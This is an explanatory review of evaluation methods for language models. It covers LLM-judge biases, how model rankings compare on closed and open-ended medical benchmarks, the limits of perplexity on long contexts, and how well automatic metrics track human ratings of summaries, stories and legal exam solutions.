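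Fan and colleagues later tested newer models as judges on Xu and colleagues' expert comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 70.0% of the time, GPT-5 68.9%, and Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, 74.2%. Always choosing the longer answer gives 68%, so the best of the three gained only about six points over that rule. On the harder *LFQA-E* comparisons, the same models reached 57.5%, 62.5% and 60.1%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

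Judges also rarely rate two answers as equally good, even when people do. GPT-4o did best of the judges tested, but of the *LFQA-E* comparisons that people had marked as ties, it called only 9.2% ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. The judges also agree little with one another. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and o1-mini was 0.43 in English and 0.31 in Chinese, and some other pairs agreed no more than chance would predict. In most of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined, the judge had missed a key point or failed to penalise irrelevant or false details.

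Settings unrelated to the answers can also change the result. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut o1-mini's average accuracy from 60.9% to 31.0%. In Chinese it fell to 5.8%, far below chance, so the model probably failed to give a usable verdict most of the time.

Xian and colleagues found that ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer, while LLM judges' scores tended to rise. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than the human ratings did. A developer who replaces ROUGE with an LLM judge may therefore see longer answers move up the ranking even if they are no better.

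Judges may also favour their own writing. Xian and colleagues had three models answer the ASQA questions and judge one another. Claude 3.5 beat GPT-4o in 81% of comparisons when Claude was the judge, 66% when GPT-4o was and 59% when Gemini 2.0 was. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Junqueira and Moreira found no such preference when GPT-4o judged the Portuguese answers. It overrated Gemini's answers more than its own.

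GPT-4o was generally lenient in that study. Its average mark for correctness was 4.93 out of 5, compared with 4.63 from the human raters, and it gave every answer full marks for clarity. One question asked where engineers had first installed a fully electric version of a particular offshore well system. The reference named Mossoró, in north-east Brazil, but a model answered that the text did not specify the place. The human raters marked this answer down, while GPT-4o gave it full marks on every quality. GPT-4o had seen the question, the supporting text and the answer, but not the reference.

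## The same models on closed and open versions of a task

If closed and open-ended tests measured the same ability, a developer could run a cheap multiple-choice test and expect the same models to write the best free answers. Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, tested this on up to 12 language models, some of them trained further on medical text. They measured accuracy on nine closed medical datasets and applied 11 metrics to nine open-ended ones. The scores disagreed in three ways:

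- Closed accuracy and open-ended scores put the models in different orders.
- Different metrics put the models in different orders on the same open-ended dataset.
- One metric gave different scores when the researchers reworded an answer or had the model answer again.

Four of the metrics were overlap scores (BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L), and three were versions of perplexity. Three more, BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT, use a language model to estimate how similar in meaning an answer is to its reference. The last was Prometheus, an open model trained to act as an LLM judge, and TER was not included.

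### Turning exam questions into open ones

One of the datasets, CareQA, has both a closed and an open-ended version. Arias-Duart and colleagues built the closed version from 5,621 four-option questions in the Spanish health ministry's specialist training exams from 2020 to 2024, and translated the questions into English with GPT-4.

To make the open version, they first removed questions that ask for the wrong option, which they identified by words such as "except" and "false". A language model then rewrote each remaining question to make sense without options, or rejected it. For example, "Which of the following acids is strongest?" has no definite answer without its list. This left 3,730 questions.

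Three reviewers then checked each question in a sample, and all three accepted the rewritten version only 65.8% of the time. The main problem was that some questions had correct answers other than the exam's. A second pass removed 961 such questions, leaving 2,769, or 49% of the original set. Unanimous acceptance rose to 73.6%, so a good number of doubtful questions probably remain.

Most questions in CareQA-Open are still closed in the sense used so far, because they have one accepted answer, but the model has to produce that answer instead of choosing it. If a good model scores badly, variety in acceptable content is therefore a less likely reason than it would be for "Why does ice float on water?".

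### Closed accuracy and open-ended scores

Among the smaller models, multiple-choice accuracy correlated positively with only one open-ended task, writing clinical notes, and only weakly. It correlated negatively with summarisation and question entailment (whether an answer to one question also answers another). Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that these tasks need little medical knowledge because the input already contains the information. Every open-ended metric correlated very weakly with multiple-choice accuracy, except for a slight correlation with each model's own perplexity on the reference text (not generative perplexity).

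The table shows their results for both versions of CareQA, with each model's rank in brackets. Lower bits per byte are better.

| Model | Closed accuracy | ROUGE-L | Prometheus | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.837 (1) | 0.087 (3) | 0.313 (5) | 1.295 (2) |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.769 (2) | 0.077 (4) | 0.319 (4) | 1.255 (1) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.733 (3) | 0.067 (5) | 0.492 (2) | 1.533 (11) |
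| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.725 (4) | 0.114 (1) | 0.130 (10) | 1.453 (9) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.701 (5) | 0.054 (10) | 0.185 (9) | 1.342 (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.700 (6) | 0.042 (11) | 0.227 (8) | 1.346 (7) |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.683 (7) | 0.027 (12) | 0.105 (11) | 1.311 (4) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 (8) | 0.057 (9) | 0.462 (3) | 1.468 (10) |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B (medical) | 0.672 (9) | 0.060 (7) | 0.302 (6) | 1.330 (5) |
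| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.650 (10) | 0.066 (6) | 0.588 (1) | 1.537 (12) |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.629 (11) | 0.058 (8) | 0.240 (7) | 1.302 (3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.607 (12) | 0.098 (2) | 0.088 (12) | 1.442 (8) |

Yi-1.5-9B ranks first by Prometheus score, sixth by ROUGE-L, tenth by closed accuracy and last by bits per byte. The Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by closed accuracy and their ranking by each open-ended score, calculated from these figures, is 0.21 for ROUGE-L, 0.22 for Prometheus and 0.28 for bits per byte. Half of the closed questions have no open counterpart.

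The ROUGE-L scores are all very low, probably because the exam's answers average only about 7 to 12 tokens. A 60-word reply that contains the correct two-word answer gets an F1 of 0.06, about the same as the scores in the table. Differences in ROUGE-L may therefore mostly reflect how long each model's replies were.

### Metrics that disagree about the same answers

Arias-Duart and colleagues also correlated the open-ended metrics with one another and found three clusters. One contained the perplexity measures, another contained only Prometheus, and the third contained the overlap scores, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore.

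The three perplexity measures (bits per byte, byte perplexity and word perplexity) correlated above 0.96 with each other on every dataset, mostly because they express the same measurement in different units. Byte perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte. On CareQA-Open, word perplexity is 2 raised to the power of about 6.8 times the bits per byte for every model. The three measures therefore always rank the models identically.

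The correlation within the overlap cluster is more informative, because BERTScore and BLEU work differently. It suggests that a paper reporting BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore together has less independent evidence than it appears to. Model rankings from different clusters hardly correlate. On CareQA-Open, the Spearman correlation is 0.06 for ROUGE-L and Prometheus, −0.08 for ROUGE-L and bits per byte, and −0.27 for Prometheus and bits per byte. A researcher could therefore change which model looks best by choosing a different metric.

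Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Scores on ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog did not correlate highly, even though both test clinical note-taking.

### Rewording an answer or sampling it again

Arias-Duart and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers to one set of medical questions six times without changing their meaning, and measured how much each metric's score varied. ROUGE varied least, BLEU also varied little, and BERTScore, BLEURT and Prometheus varied most. In a second test, each model answered every CareQA-Open question 11 times. BLEU and ROUGE-2 were the most consistent of the overlap scores, while BLEURT and Prometheus were the least consistent metrics overall. Perplexity did not vary, because it uses the reference text and not the model's answers.

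They suggest that overlap scores are stable because paraphrases usually keep medical terms, such as the names of drugs and diagnoses, even when the sentence structure changes. These terms are the words most likely to match the reference.

A metric can be stable when an answer is reworded and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One CareQA question describes a patient with dilated pupils, yawning, cramps and nausea. The reference diagnosis is "Opioid abstinence", a literal translation of the Spanish term for opioid withdrawal. "The diagnosis is opioid withdrawal" and "Opioid withdrawal is the diagnosis" both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.29, but so does "Opioid overdose is the diagnosis", which is wrong. On the medical questions that Yim and colleagues studied, overlap scores only weakly followed experts' ratings.

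Part of the stability may also come from how Arias-Duart and colleagues calculated it. They divided each metric's variance by its range to put the metrics on a common scale. But variance is in squared units, so metrics with a narrow range still look more stable. Suppose two metrics rate answers identically, except that one runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.1. The second has a variance 100 times smaller and a range 10 times smaller, so it looks 10 times as stable. Average BLEU scores had a narrow range on the rewording dataset, where no model's average was above 0.016.

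Variation in Prometheus's scores is a weakness when only the wording has changed. Arias-Duart and colleagues attribute this variation partly to the judge's sensitivity to punctuation and formatting. Variation between repeated answers is harder to interpret, because if a model answers "Canberra" the first time and "Sydney" the second, a good metric should score them differently.

### Relaxed Perplexity

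Ordinary perplexity has the opposite problem to that of Prometheus. It is stable, but it doesn't credit a model for reaching the right answer after some introductory text. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of its answer and 0.95 after it has written "The capital of Australia is". The perplexity of "Canberra" as a complete answer is 100, although the model almost always gives the right city. Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed Relaxed Perplexity to measure how likely the target (the reference answer) is to appear anywhere in the model's output. It works as follows:

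1. The program has the model write the first i tokens of several possible answers.
2. It calculates the probability that the target comes next after each of these openings.
3. It combines these probabilities into one value for position i, written P(Aᵢ | Bᵢ). Here Aᵢ is the event that the target comes next, and Bᵢ is the event that the model has written an opening of i tokens.
4. It repeats this for positions from 0 up to a limit n and combines the results.

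The exact value in step 3 is an average over every possible opening, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. There are too many openings to check, so the program samples ten and keeps the five most likely. It also drops the weights, because the probability of any particular opening shrinks quickly with length, and answers that come after a long opening would count for almost nothing. The result is not a true probability, since a target with a probability of 0.5 after each of the five openings gets a total of 2.5.

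The published formula for step 4 is:

Relaxed Perplexity = exp(−(ln P(A₀ | B₀) + … + ln P(Aₙ | Bₙ)) / (n + length of target))

This formula doesn't match the stated aim. The paper defines the chance that the target appears at any point as the sum of the probabilities at each position, but the formula adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The appendix repeats the sum of logarithms and describes it as the cost of encoding the answer "anywhere" in the output, which does not resolve the difference.

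Suppose the program checks four positions for a two-token target. Model A gives the target a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.001 at the other three. Model B gives it 0.05 at all four. The probabilities sum to 0.903 for model A and 0.20 for model B, so model A is much more likely to produce the answer. But model A gets a Relaxed Perplexity of 64 and model B gets 11, and lower is better. This happens because the formula multiplies the probabilities, which penalises a model for every position where the answer would be out of place.

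The program also saves time by checking only every eighth or sixteenth position, and could miss the one where the answer belongs. The target is still a fixed string, so a model that writes "opioid withdrawal" gets no direct credit when the target is "opioid abstinence". Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that most datasets would need their reference answers prepared first.

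They tested the metric on OLAPH, a set of medical questions that measures factual accuracy, and concluded that it favoured medically trained models more than ordinary perplexity did. This is true of two of the three medical models. Among the 11 models with results, JSL-MedLlama rose from seventh to first and Med42 from fifth to fourth, but BioMistral fell from fourth to seventh. The paper also reports the log-probabilities separately, and these rank JSL-MedLlama ninth, Med42 seventh and BioMistral first. Different answer lengths and averaging over questions may explain why the two rankings disagree.

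Even if Relaxed Perplexity consistently rated medical models better, that would be weak evidence that it measures answer quality, because medical training doesn't guarantee better answers. The same three models came seventh, ninth and eleventh of 12 on closed CareQA, though two of them were third and fourth on another exam dataset, MedMCQA. A better test would compare Relaxed Perplexity with experts' marks for the same answers, which the paper does not do.

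### What a weak correlation can mean

A weak correlation between closed accuracy and open-ended scores could mean that choosing an answer and writing one are different abilities. But it could also come from the small number of models, the prompt format or the metrics.

With 12 models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. A measured value of 0.21 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so these results can't show that closed and open-ended performance are unrelated.

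The prompt format may also have changed the models' ranking. Chat models are normally prompted with a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the template lowered multiple-choice accuracy but improved open-ended answers, so they left it out of both to keep the comparison fair. This probably hurt some models more than others. Med42's average BERTScore was 0.293 on CareQA-Open but above 0.8 on the other open-ended datasets, which suggests that many of its CareQA-Open answers were empty.

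Noisy metrics are probably a large part of the explanation. Closed accuracy correlated moderately with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, so it was somewhat related to how people judged free answers. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested this more directly on three sets of questions about images. An LLM judge's marks for the open answers had correlations of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 with scores on multiple-choice versions, but only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00 with rule-based marks for the same open answers. The study treats the LLM judge's marks as correct, which favours whichever method agrees with them, but the gap is very large.

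Two studies from 2026 found that models mostly rank in the same order on closed and open versions of a task when LLM judges compare the free answers with a reference. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about that day's BBC stories, with and without five options. Without the options, accuracy over 850 pairs of answers fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the judge. It fell by 22 percentage points for the weakest chatbot and by 11 to 13 for the strongest, but all three judges' scores put the six in the same order as the multiple-choice scores.

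In *ORQA* (2026), Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj gave 15 models 480 questions about the rules and procedures of 116 occupations. Claude Opus 4.6 led the multiple-choice version with 62.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 60.3%. GPT-5.4 led the open version with 54.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 53.1%, and the models' ranking was otherwise similar. The gaps between these two models are small enough that their order could easily reverse by chance.

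Models can rank in the same order in both formats even if a model gets different questions right in each. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five models on questions about long recordings in both formats, with a judge marking the open answers against a rubric. Open answers averaged 53.8 out of 100 on questions the model had got right in multiple choice, and 34.1 on those it had got wrong. A randomly chosen answer from the first group scores higher than one from the second about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In 19% of cases a model passed only the multiple-choice version, and in 6% only the open one. The options sometimes misled models that could answer without them. On one question, all five gave the right answer in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

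Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, wrote 11,842 exam questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. One model, GLM4-9B, solved only 12.1% of the test questions in all four formats. Further training on all the formats raised this to 19.6%, while further training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy. This is good evidence that answering in a particular format is partly a separate skill. Reviewers judged that about 8% of the rewritten questions no longer had the intended answer, so some failures come from the questions.

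The ranking can change even with better marking. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues removed the options from two difficult tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and had a language model check each free answer against the reference. It agreed with human markers about as well as they agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and several of the 17 models changed rank significantly. Like the CareQA team, the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions, which were too vague without options or had several answers.

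Multiple choice can also reward a model for spotting patterns in the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option on MMLU-Pro without seeing the question. It was correct 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The score of a model that relies on such patterns would drop more than others when the options are removed, which is a reason to expect some real changes in rank.

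CareQA may now be too easy to distinguish between strong models. In *Medmarks* (2026), Warner, Grandhi and colleagues tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and the average score on closed CareQA was 0.825, among the highest. *Medmarks* used LLM judges instead of overlap scores for open-ended tasks, but models still ranked differently on these than on tasks with answers that a program can check. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the program-checked tasks and eighth of the 12 models tested on the open-ended ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the difference could come from the subject matter as well as the format.

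## Coherence and correctness in long documents

A long document may give one figure on its first page and a different one for the same quantity on its sixth, or rely on a result before explaining it. To notice such faults, a reader has to connect passages hundreds or thousands of words apart. These faults hardly affect BLEU, which compares runs of at most four words, ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, or perplexity, which averages over every token.

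### Shuffling a perfect document

Suppose a generated text is identical to its reference, with 100 sentences of 20 words each, and someone then shuffles the sentences. If the text was an argument, it would be close to unreadable, but every sentence would still have an exact copy in the reference.

ROUGE-1 stays at 1 because the words are the same. BLEU, with the whole document scored as one text, loses only the n-grams that cross from one sentence into the next. Each sentence keeps its 19 two-word runs, 18 three-word runs and 17 four-word runs, so:

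BLEU = (1 × 1,900/1,999 × 1,800/1,998 × 1,700/1,997)^(1/4) = 0.92

When a text's sentences are shuffled, its ROUGE-L score against the original depends on the version used. The sentence-by-sentence version, meant for summaries, finds an exact copy of each sentence and gives 1. The simpler version looks for the longest common subsequence of the two whole texts. If 100 sentences of 20 words each are put in random order, the longest subsequence still in the original order usually has about 16 sentences, which is 320 of the 2,000 words, for a score of about 0.16. Google's widely used ROUGE package offers both versions, as rougeLsum and rougeL. Because rougeLsum splits a text only at line breaks, the two give the same result if the text has none.

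If a program calculating TER could shift whole sentences, it would leave the same 16 sentences where they are and move the other 84 into place, and 84 edits over 2,000 words is a TER of 0.04. Common software does not allow this. sacreBLEU, which calculates TER as well as BLEU, shifts at most ten words at a time, by at most 50 words. Most of the shuffled sentences are hundreds of words from where they belong, so the program has to count most of the differences word by word, and TER is many times higher.

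The table compares the shuffled text with one in which only the two halves are swapped. The figures exclude accidental matches between unrelated sentences.

| Score | Sentences shuffled | Halves swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BLEU | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L, sentence by sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L, whole text | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| TER, unlimited shifts | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
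| TER, sacreBLEU's limits | much higher | much higher |

Swapping the halves of a document may do no harm, for instance if a report has one chapter on Norway and one on Chile, but whole-text ROUGE-L still falls by half. The two scores that respond to order, whole-text ROUGE-L and TER with limited shifts, therefore respond to how far the words have moved, whether or not the move makes the text worse.

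A false statement also changes the scores less in a longer text. In the six-word sentence about Australia, replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" cut BLEU from 1 to 0.76. The same change in a 2,000-word text that otherwise matches its reference cuts BLEU to 0.999 and raises TER from 0 to 0.0005. The effect would be no larger if the text named Canberra as the capital in its first paragraph and Sydney in its last, contradicting itself. In real documents, ordinary differences in wording from the reference would hide an effect this small.

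### Perplexity over long contexts

Held-out perplexity has a similar problem with dilution. Take a text of 10,000 tokens in which 9,900 are predictable from the sentences around them. The other 100 depend on something thousands of tokens earlier, such as the name of a witness. Model A uses the distant passage and gives each of these 100 tokens a probability of 0.5. Model B does not, and gives each of them 0.001. The difference in average negative log-probability is:

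100 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) / 10,000 = 0.062

Perplexity therefore rises by a factor of e^0.062, or about 6%, for example from 10 to 10.6. Model B could fully offset this by giving each of the other tokens a probability about 6.5% higher, such as 0.32 instead of 0.30. Veličković and colleagues used the same averaging effect in their proof about copied strings.

*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) examined how much of the preceding text a language model needs to predict each token correctly and confidently. For most tokens, a short stretch of nearby text was enough, even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. Perplexity on such documents therefore mostly measures short-range prediction.

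Developers used perplexity to show that their models could process very long texts, partly because no comprehensive benchmark had questions about documents of 100,000 tokens or more. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models with long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) on perplexity and on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. Perplexity disagreed with performance on most of the tasks. LLaMA 2, which has a window of only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to those of the long-context models. ALiBi, a design that makes a model concentrate on nearby text, keeps perplexity low on texts longer than any in training. Its focus on nearby text may explain this, so the low perplexity need not mean that the model uses the extra length.

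*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites two further groups who found that perplexity on long contexts did not reflect comprehension. But on short texts, according to the survey, lower perplexity consistently predicts better results. Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between bits per character and benchmark scores, but this is evidence about short texts, because they gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens.

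*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on arithmetic problems in long contexts, with and without position interpolation, which rescales the markers of each token's position so that a long text fits the range used in training. Without position interpolation, perplexity rose above 100 once the text was longer than those in training. With it, perplexity was 4.39 at 8,192 tokens and 15.38 at 16,384. But on the answer tokens alone, perplexity at 16,384 tokens was about 16, while guessing each digit at random would have given 10. Position interpolation had greatly lowered overall perplexity, but the model still predicted the answers worse than random guessing would. On ordinary prose, the method kept perplexity close to the original model's, so the damage may be specific to tasks that need exact information.

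One remedy is to score only the tokens that depend on the distant text. LongPPL, a metric from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), finds those tokens by comparing a model's predictions given a long context with its predictions given a short one. In the example above, it would ideally average over only the 100 dependent tokens, giving model A a score of 2 and model B a score of 1,000. According to the survey, LongPPL correlates robustly with performance on long-context tasks.

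LongPPL is less useful when a text has few distant connections. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures of how well different styles of step-by-step reasoning work for a small model, Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a Spearman correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning chains were short, so LongPPL's correction for long contexts had little to correct and may have removed useful evidence.

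All of this work tests how well models predict existing long texts. A model with an excellent LongPPL on existing reports may still write an incoherent report.

### Ratings of summaries

Studies of long texts written by models are rarer, and in 2024 one obstacle was that most models wrote short texts even when asked for long ones. In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) asked nine models for texts of at least 16,000 words. GPT-4o averaged 1,368 words, and only three models wrote more than 3,000 under any of the length requirements.

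Que and colleagues compared metrics on a more manageable task, in which seven models summarised documents of 3,000 to 6,000 words. They calculated the Spearman correlation between human ratings of the summaries and several automatic scores.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Checklist, with weights fitted to human ratings | 0.32 |
| Checklist, simple average | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o's overall mark, with the checklist in the prompt | 0.15 |
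| Perplexity | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o's overall mark | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.06 |
| BLEU | −0.07 |

GPT-4o graded each summary against a checklist of four to six specific questions, which gave better results than asking it for one overall mark. BLEU and ROUGE-L were indistinguishable from zero.

The positive correlation for perplexity probably means that people slightly preferred the less predictable summaries, although lower perplexity is usually considered better. Que and colleagues' measure of repetition, where lower is better, has a negative correlation, so they appear to have used the raw values without reversing any signs. The models' averages fit this reading. Of the seven models, LLaMA-3.1-70B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the lowest perplexities (12.7 and 13.7) and the most repetition, which is common in very probable text. People ranked them fifth and sixth. LLaMA-3.1-70B also had the highest BLEU.

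The study provides limited evidence about long documents. Its sources were long, but six of the seven models wrote summaries averaging only 388 to 894 words. The models' average human ratings ranged only from 7.30 to 7.89 out of 10, which leaves little difference for a metric to detect. Que and colleagues also admit that people find it hard to give a long text a single mark.

The comparison also favored the checklist, because its weights came from human ratings of four of the same seven models. The published p-values imply that the two checklist scores were calculated from about 235 summaries and the other methods' scores from about 700, so the results may not be directly comparable. The checklist still has a large lead over BLEU and ROUGE-L, but its correlation of 0.32 is modest.

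### Relevant summaries and accurate ones

A text can cover the right material but describe it inaccurately, and a single rating can hide this. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage and accuracy separately. The study used 24 systems to summarise scientific papers and government reports averaging more than 6,000 tokens. Three annotators read 408 of the summaries, each 5 to 15 sentences long. Relevance was the share of the reference summary's main ideas that appeared in the generated summary, and factual consistency was the share of generated sentences that agreed with the source document. The table shows Pearson correlations with the annotators' scores.

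| Metric | Relevance, papers | Relevance, reports | Consistency, papers | Consistency, reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| BARTScore, after further training | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

ROUGE-1 was the best of 14 metrics for relevance, partly because the annotators judged relevance against the reference, which ROUGE also uses. Koh and colleagues suggest that the formal style of both kinds of document helped as well, and warn that ROUGE may do worse when summaries paraphrase more freely. No overlap score's correlation with factual consistency was distinguishable from zero.

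BARTScore is the average log-probability that BART, a summarisation model, assigns to each token of a summary, given the source document and the summary so far. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives the summary's perplexity given its source. Low perplexity was therefore evidence of accuracy in this setting, unlike in the tests of generative perplexity on web text. The source document probably explains the difference, because a model that has the source tends to assign a low probability to false claims about it, whereas without the source the probability depends only on how ordinary the claim sounds.

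The scoring model also has to be trained on the kind of document it scores. On government reports, BARTScore's correlation with consistency was 0.51 when BART was trained on summaries of government reports, but only 0.19 when it was trained on summaries of scientific papers. Even the better version correlated weakly with relevance, because a summary can be accurate but still leave out the main point.

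Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when developers optimise directly for ROUGE. Half of their systems read only the first 1,000 to 8,000 or so tokens of each document. The other half read sentences that a program had chosen to maximise ROUGE-2 against the reference. This would be cheating in a real evaluation, but it is a good test of where the method leads. With 1,000 tokens of input, selecting sentences this way raised the ROUGE-1 of a PEGASUS-based system from 44.2 to 50.5 on papers and from 57.2 to 63.5 on reports.

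The annotators found the second group's summaries more relevant but often less accurate. This is probably because the input was less coherent, with sentences taken from different parts of a document without the passages that connected them. These systems more often combined separate statements in ways the source did not support. Across all the systems, 35% of paper summaries and 81% of report summaries contained at least one factual error, so a system could score high on ROUGE and still often make false statements.

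Specialised metrics that check a summary one sentence or one question at a time were also poor at detecting coherence errors such as wrongly linked sentences. BARTScore did better, probably because the probability it assigns to each token depends on everything earlier in the summary.

### Perplexity and stories

Perplexity had the opposite relation to quality in a study of fiction. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent language models. The models were told to write 200 to 500 words, so these are not long documents, but a story depends on its parts fitting together more than most texts of that length. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities.

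Stories with lower perplexity tended to get slightly better ratings. The strongest Spearman correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness (whether the story satisfied the reader and the prompt) and −0.21 for elaboration (richness of detail). A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Each story had only about two ratings on average, which would weaken the correlation for any metric.

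Nearly all of this link came from the human stories, where it was strongest for fluency and effectiveness. For the machine-written stories, perplexity and human ratings were hardly related. Reddit stories vary widely in polish, and clumsy sentences are hard to predict, so the weakest writing may have had the highest perplexity. In *HelloBench*, the two models with the lowest perplexity were the ones that repeated themselves. Both results fit the earlier evidence that quality peaks between very predictable and very surprising text. If so, lower perplexity is better only when most of the texts are on the surprising side of that peak.

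A measure of how much a story's sentences differ in meaning was a clearer sign of coherence. Among the machine-written stories, it was the only automatic score with an absolute correlation above 0.2. Stories whose sentences varied more in meaning got lower ratings for fluency, which included whether ideas followed logically from one another. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers dislike variety when nothing connects the ideas.

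An LLM judge did not solve this problem. Llama-3.3-70B gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for fluency and creativity, and rated the human stories lower on average for all 11 qualities. People saw little difference between the two, although they rated the machine's stories higher for authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues used only one LLM judge, so other models might be less biased.

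### Where overlap worked on long answers

BLEU and ROUGE did much better in a test on German law exams, in which candidates write a full solution to an invented case. In *BenGER* (2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues compared solutions by people and by 12 language models with references by legal experts. The models' average solution lengths ranged from 691 to 2,355 words. For each of 15 cases, human graders marked one solution written by a person alone, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three graders marked each solution out of 100 without knowing its origin. The table shows Pearson correlations with their average marks.

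| Method | 30 solutions by people, with or without AI | 15 solutions by models | All 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 | 0.64 | – |

The overlap scores did about as well as an LLM judge with a detailed marking scheme. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE's correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. Even the lower end is far above the correlations for the summaries in *HelloBench*.

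The form of the exam is the most likely reason. A German exam solution states which legal rule might apply, defines its conditions, applies them to the facts and gives the result. Definitions and references to statutes have nearly fixed wording, so two good solutions share many phrases, which a solution that relies on the wrong statute will lack. Nagl and colleagues give this explanation, and it fits the general pattern that overlap measures work better where good answers vary less.

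Two features of the test also helped the overlap scores. The graders marked against the same reference solution that the overlap scores used, although the scheme allowed credit for defensible alternatives. The models' solutions also varied widely in quality, with average human marks ranging from 19.9 to 77.6. A metric can separate answers that far apart more easily than it can rank the closely matched models in *HelloBench*.

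Length is a more serious concern. Nagl and colleagues report that controlling for it weakened the correlation between overlap and human marks but did not remove it. Across their 12 models, average BLEU and average solution length have a Spearman correlation of 0.95, which suggests that BLEU depends heavily on length. For ROUGE, the correlation is 0.68. BLEU's brevity penalty would produce this dependence if the references were longer than most of the solutions.

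Longer solutions tended to get higher marks from the LLM judge, with a correlation of 0.63, so BLEU's success may come partly from rewarding length. But Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average mark from the judge with 1,422 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 2,355 words and came fifth. Sonnet ranked second on BLEU and Opus sixth. Opus ranked third on ROUGE and Sonnet seventh, which is closer to the judge's order.

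The scores were much less useful on the same study's 531 short legal questions, each of which asked for a yes or no and a brief reason. Only an LLM judge's marks were available for comparison on these questions. ROUGE's correlation with the judge's marks was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for the models' solutions to the 15 long cases, and BLEU's was 0.13, compared with 0.58. Llama 4 had the highest BLEU and ROUGE of the 12 models on the short questions but came ninth in the judge's marks. An answer with the wrong decision lost up to 40 points, even though the error may change only one word.

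The result on long solutions is also weak evidence that overlap measures coherence. The marking scheme gave ten points for following the legal method and five for organisation, but candidates who know which rules apply usually know what order to discuss them in. BLEU may therefore have correlated with the marks for structure only because the solutions with better content were also better organised. Nagl and colleagues did not test solutions with the right content in the wrong order.
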